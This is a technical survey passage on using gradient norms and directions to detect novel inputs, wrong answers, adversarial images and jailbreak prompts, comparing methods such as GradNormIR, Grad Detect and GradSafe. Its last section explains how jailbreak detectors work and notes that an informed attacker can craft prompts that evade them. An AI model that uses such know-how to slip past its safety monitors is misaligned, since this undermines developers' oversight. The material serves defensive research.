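| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 (%) | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 26.55 | 0.946 | 68.45 | 0.812 |
| ASH | 15.05 | 0.966 | 41.40 | 0.900 |
| ConjNorm | 13.92 | 0.972 | 28.27 | 0.925 |
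| Gradient Short-Circuit | 7.91 | 0.980 | 23.15 | 0.936 |

The gain over plain energy is large, and energy is the right baseline because the method computes the same score as its final step. GradNorm isn't in the comparison. The novel images are mostly far-OOD, such as house numbers, scenes and textures, so these averages give little information about near-OOD detection. Combining the method with ASH raised FPR95 to 10.62% on CIFAR-10, perhaps because both methods remove features and together remove too many.

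These results support using sensitivity to decide which features to suppress, but not the claim that novel inputs produce larger weight gradients. The method takes gradients with respect to features, not weights, and discards their size after choosing which features to suppress.

### Time and memory

GradNorm itself adds almost no compute. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features and has 1,000 outputs, so its weight gradient has about two million entries, but the closed form needs only a sum over the features and a sum over the output errors. It also works on a whole batch at once, because each image has its own features and probabilities.

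Gradients from earlier layers require backpropagation. In a fully connected layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, the forward pass takes $mn$ multiplications. The backward pass takes another $mn$ to send the error to the previous layer and $mn$ more to compute the weight gradient. A full gradient therefore roughly triples the arithmetic. The program also has to keep every layer's activations until the backward pass reaches them, whereas a forward pass alone can discard them as it goes.

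Batching is also a problem because ordinary backpropagation sums the gradients of all the images in a batch. This works for training, but a detector needs the norm of each image's gradient. If two images have gradients (3, −4) and (−3, 4), each gradient has norm 5, but their sum is zero. Processing one image at a time gives the right norms but leaves much of a GPU idle.

Storing a separate gradient for each image takes a lot of memory. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so one gradient takes 102 megabytes at four bytes per entry, and a batch of 200 images takes about 20 gigabytes. A program that only needs norms can process one layer at a time, keeping each image's norm and discarding the gradient. The largest layer has about 2.4 million weights, so this method needs at most about 1.9 gigabytes for the gradients of the same batch. For fully connected layers, Goodfellow's product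 formula gives the norms without forming the gradients. For convolutional layers, the program has to add up the contributions from all image positions before taking the norm.

Detectors that avoid gradients can also be slow. *OpenOOD v1.5* timed its detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. The top softmax probability and ReAct took little longer than an ordinary forward pass, but some detectors, including ASH and KNN, could take orders of magnitude longer. KNN also has to store features from the training data, while GradNorm doesn't store any. Storing 2,048 features for each of the 1.2 million ImageNet training images would take about 10 gigabytes.

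Training on each input takes far longer than computing one gradient. In the VAE tests by Choi and colleagues, likelihood regret, which requires this training, took about 44 times as long per image as ROSE, which uses one gradient.

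## Language models, retrieval and adversarial inputs

A language model avoids the classifier's missing-label problem because it predicts each token from the tokens before it, and the text contains the correct next token. A detector can therefore backpropagate a loss without inventing a label, as in an autoencoder. But the size of the gradient also depends on the text's length, its vocabulary and the model. In recent tests on question answering, the squared gradient norm alone performed close to chance, and a trained classifier that compares gradient directions did much better.

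### Length, rare words and repetition

For a text of $T$ tokens, the usual loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. It needs only a forward pass, so it is the counterpart of an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the obvious baseline for a gradient score.

The gradient of $L$ is the average of $T$ token gradients, whose random parts partly cancel, so longer texts tend to have smaller gradients. If the token gradients are uncorrelated, with mean zero and a typical norm of 10, the average has a typical norm of 2 for a text of 25 tokens and 0.5 for one of 400. A short familiar message can therefore score higher than a long unfamiliar article. Summing the token losses instead gives norms of 50 and 200, so longer texts tend to score higher. Tokens in real texts are correlated, which changes these numbers, but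 a detector should still compare each text with normal texts of similar length.

Rare words can also raise the gradient norm. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) argues that a very frequent token adds almost no new information, so the gradient for its embedding (the vector that represents the token) approaches zero. It also reports that gradient magnitude during training fell as token frequency rose. *Ember* (2026), a paper on an optimiser, seems to find the opposite. In training batches, the squared gradient of a token's embedding had a correlation of 0.976 with the token's frequency.

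Both findings can hold if one describes a single occurrence of a token and the other adds up all its occurrences in a batch. Suppose one token makes up 1% of the text and another 0.01%, and each occurrence of the rare token has a gradient three times as long as that of the common one. If the gradients from different occurrences point in random directions, the common token's total squared gradient is still about 11 times as large, because the token occurs 100 times as often. But a novelty detector scores one text at a time, and a rare chemical name may occur as often in that text as a common word, so the name could raise the score of an otherwise familiar text.

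Large gradients can even come from repetitive text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training the OLMo 2 language models, examined training batches in which the gradient norm or the loss spiked. Many contained long runs of the same short phrase. Leaving these runs out of the loss removed many of the gradient spikes, though not all. Repeated phrases may cause spikes because their token gradients point the same way and so don't cancel when averaged. They don't do so reliably, since a sequence that caused a spike in a larger model might not cause one in a smaller model trained on the same data. The report also measured the norms of whole batches during training, which give only indirect evidence about scoring single texts with a finished model.

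### GradNormIR

A dense retriever turns each text into a vector and answers a query by returning the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. It has no next token to predict. Its usual training loss needs a query, a relevant document and some irrelevant ones, but nobody has yet asked any queries about a newly arrived collection. GradNormIR, the method in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, makes substitutes from the collection itself:

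1. Treat a document $d$ as the query, and randomly set 2% of its representation to zero.
2. Take the eight documents most similar to $d$ as the relevant ones.
3. For each relevant document $d^+$, take four similar documents from outside $d$'s closest neighbours as the irrelevant ones, $d^-_j$.
4. Compute the L2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the retriever's weights, and average it over the eight relevant documents.

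The loss for each relevant document is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{s(d,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(d,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{s(d,d^-_j)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors and $\tau$ is a temperature, usually 0.05. A high norm means novel. The retriever's own similarities choose the target, much as a classifier's predicted class can serve as its target. The random zeros are there to expose unstable representations. If the retriever handles $d$ poorly, a small disturbance should change which documents seem relevant and increase the gradient.

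The score also depends on how closely other documents in the collection resemble $d$. If the relevant document has a similarity of 0.8 and the four irrelevant ones 0.6, the loss is 0.07, and its derivative with respect to the relevant document's similarity has size 1.4. If the irrelevant ones are at 0.7 instead, the loss is 0.43 and the derivative has size 7.0. A familiar document with many near-duplicates could therefore get a high score, and the same document could score differently in another collection.

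Crowding makes documents harder to retrieve, and the paper tests retrieval. It defines a document as OOD if the retriever fails to return it among the top 100 results for a relevant query. This isn't the same as being unlike the training data. If a query has 500 relevant documents, at least 400 must fall outside the top 100, even if all 500 resemble the training data.

The experiments use four retrievers and ten document collections from the BEIR benchmark. GradNormIR flags a document if its gradient norm exceeds a typical value for 3,000 documents from Natural Questions, which all four retrievers were trained on. The paper describes this value as a median in one place and an average in another. A median threshold would necessarily flag half of these normal documents.

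The table shows how often the retriever found documents for their relevant queries, in percent, averaged over the ten collections. A lower rate for flagged documents means better detection. The rival methods use distances between representations or questions written by a language model. (The averages for all documents are recalculated from the ten individual results, which differ from the printed averages by up to 0.8 points.)

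| Retriever | All documents | Flagged by the best rival | Flagged by GradNormIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 72.8 | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| Contriever | 66.2 | 63.9 | 61.5 |
| E5 | 69.8 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| GTE | 72.8 | 71.7 | 68.6 |

GradNormIR did best with every retriever, but the retrievers still found the flagged documents more than 60% of the time. Most of the improvement came from a few collections. With BGE, the rate fell from 59.7% to 31.5% on DBPedia but only from 80.3% to 79.2% on FiQA, a set of financial questions. None of the methods it was compared with uses the contrastive loss itself, which a forward pass provides, so the results don't show whether the gradient was necessary.

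The score works better for choosing between retrievers. For each collection, the experimenters picked whichever of four retrievers had the smallest share of flagged documents. The chosen retriever was the best for five collections, within one percentage point of the best for four others, and 4.7 points below the best on FiQA.

In the last experiment, the ten collections arrived one after another, and Contriever trained on a new collection only if GradNormIR had flagged more than half of its documents, which happened six times. Without any updates, performance fell to about 80% of what separately trained retrievers achieved, while updating every time kept it near 90%. From the sixth collection onwards, selective updates did better than updating every time. However, this result comes from one retriever and one order of arrival, and the 50% threshold was chosen using the same collections. Computing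 the gradients for 15,000 documents took two and a half hours on four GPUs, compared with six minutes for retrieval.

### The squared norm and wrong answers

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) measures uncertainty with the squared norm of the output's gradient. It derives this measure from the Bayesian output variance by replacing the covariance of the weights with the identity matrix, mainly because developers rarely release a language model's training data and a covariance estimated from other data can be misleading.

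One test of this used a small language model that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. When the covariance was estimated from posts on one broad subject, the uncertainty rankings had correlations of 0.920 to 0.962 with the reference ranking. Using the identity matrix instead gave a correlation of 0.979. A covariance estimated from a representative sample of all the subjects did slightly better, at 0.984, so these results favor the identity matrix only when no such sample is available.

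The score uses the gradient of the token's probability instead of the gradient of the usual loss. If a sigmoid turns a single logit into the probability $p$, the loss gradient is proportional to $1-p$ and the probability gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the token | Factor in the loss gradient | Factor in the probability gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
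| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

A very surprising token therefore contributes as little to the score as a fully expected one. This would make the score a poor detector of unfamiliar text, but it matters less for answers the model generated itself, which rarely contain tokens it assigned a very low probability. Grünefeld and colleagues chose not to test on OOD detection because Bayesian uncertainty depends on which weights are plausible rather than on distance from the training data. A linear classifier, for example, can make a very confident prediction for an input far from all its training data.

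Grünefeld and colleagues score a whole answer by averaging the probability gradients of its tokens and taking the squared norm of the average. They test whether this score predicts wrong answers from four language models on TriviaQA, which asks for facts, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows mean AUROCs.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
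| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance, $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, and P(True) is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. The output variance beat the gradient norm on both benchmarks. It needs only a forward pass and uses the same token probabilities as perplexity, which the comparison doesn't include. Adding the gradient norm to the output variance helped on TruthfulQA (p = 0.018) but made no significant difference on TriviaQA. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model can be equally confident in right and wrong facts, so its uncertainty is of little use for detecting its factual errors.

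The score also doesn't transfer between models. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores of three models and tested it on the fourth, it did no better than chance. The relationship between gradient norm and correctness sometimes reversed, and dividing by the squared norm of the model's weights didn't fix this. For every new model, an engineer would have to check the threshold and whether a high score indicates a correct or an incorrect output.

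### Gradient direction and wrong answers

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) discards gradient magnitude because it varies with text length and vocabulary. Its detector follows a question with a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply for one set of weights in each layer. It measures the cosine between each layer's gradient and the average gradients of questions the model had answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. A small transformer, trained on labelled examples, turns these cosines into a prediction.

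The next table shows the range of AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, across eleven models of 1 to 12 billion parameters.

| Method | Uses labelled answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 0.57–0.63 |
| Confidence (top softmax probability) | No | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.74–0.81 |
| Classifier on last-layer activations | Yes | 0.69–0.77 |
| Grad Detect | Yes | 0.81–0.86 |

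The gain over perplexity is large, but perplexity isn't trained on labelled answers. The activation classifier is a closer comparison, and Grad Detect beat it by 0.09 to 0.14. But that classifier did worse than plain confidence on all eleven models, and it used only one layer while Grad Detect used all of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gradient adds information.

Kamat and colleagues emphasise the last five layers, which alone keep 98–99% of the detector's accuracy. But the first five layers keep 96–97%, so the signal is spread through the network. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate, which is roughly two thirds of an accuracy of 76%.

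The gradient depends only on the question and the fixed reply, so a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question would get the same score. Grad Detect therefore predicts which questions a model is likely to get wrong. Some of these questions may be unfamiliar, but others may concern common misconceptions that appear often in its training data.

### Images altered to fool a classifier

An adversarial image is one altered to make a classifier mislabel it. Lee and colleagues tested whether their detector, a small classifier trained on each layer's gradient norm, could tell clean CIFAR-10 images from images altered by seven standard attacks. The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-18, first with the detector trained on the same attack it was tested on, and then with it trained only on an attack called BIM.

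| Attack | Mahalanobis, same attack | Gradients, same attack | Mahalanobis, BIM only | Gradients, BIM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.901 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| C&W | 0.928 | 0.971 | 0.867 | 0.950 |
| PGD | 0.760 | 0.958 | 0.610 | 0.949 |
| IterLL | 0.921 | 0.982 | 0.815 | 0.951 |
| Semantic | 0.844 | 0.902 | 0.706 | 0.605 |
| AutoAttack | 0.960 | 0.993 | 0.857 | 0.977 |

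These results are stronger than the method's results on new kinds of object. When trained only on BIM, the gradient detector had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the six unseen attacks. On the sixth, the semantic attack, its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.61 in all four combinations of network and training attack.

Softmax confidence failed to detect images altered by AutoAttack, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0.06%. The AUROC of the top softmax probability was 0.051, so the network was usually more confident about altered images than about clean ones. The detector based on gradient norms still separated the two, but it had learned the pattern of norms from labelled attacks, so its success doesn't show that altered images have larger gradients.

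How the gradient detector compares with other methods also varies by network. Lee and colleagues state that it beats all the other methods on the semantic attack, but on a DenseNet it scored 0.896, lower than the 0.941 scored by a method from Hu and colleagues.

### Harmful prompts and informed attackers

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) detects jailbreaks by pairing each prompt with a reply that agrees to the request and computing the gradient of the loss. On certain "safety-critical" weights, jailbreaks produce gradients that are similar to one another and different from those of harmless prompts.

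GradSafe scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and a reference gradient from unsafe prompts. Like Grad Detect, it ignores the gradient's magnitude, so its results aren't evidence about magnitude as a signal. Xie and colleagues report that GradSafe, using the language model Llama-2 without further training, outperformed Llama Guard on two sets of test prompts, ToxicChat and XSTest. Llama Guard's developers had fine-tuned it on a large dataset to detect unsafe prompts.

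Such comparisons don't cover an attacker who knows how the detector computes its score. That attacker can look for inputs that both deceive the model and score as normal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that GradSafe became ineffective against this kind of attacker.

That result concerns gradient direction, and a detector based on gradient norms could behave differently. The seven image attacks don't show whether it would, because they were standard attacks that targeted only the classifier. A gradient norm has no obvious protection against an attacker with access to the model, who can compute it as easily as the defender can. The high AUROCs on adversarial images are therefore evidence only about attackers who don't try to evade the detector.
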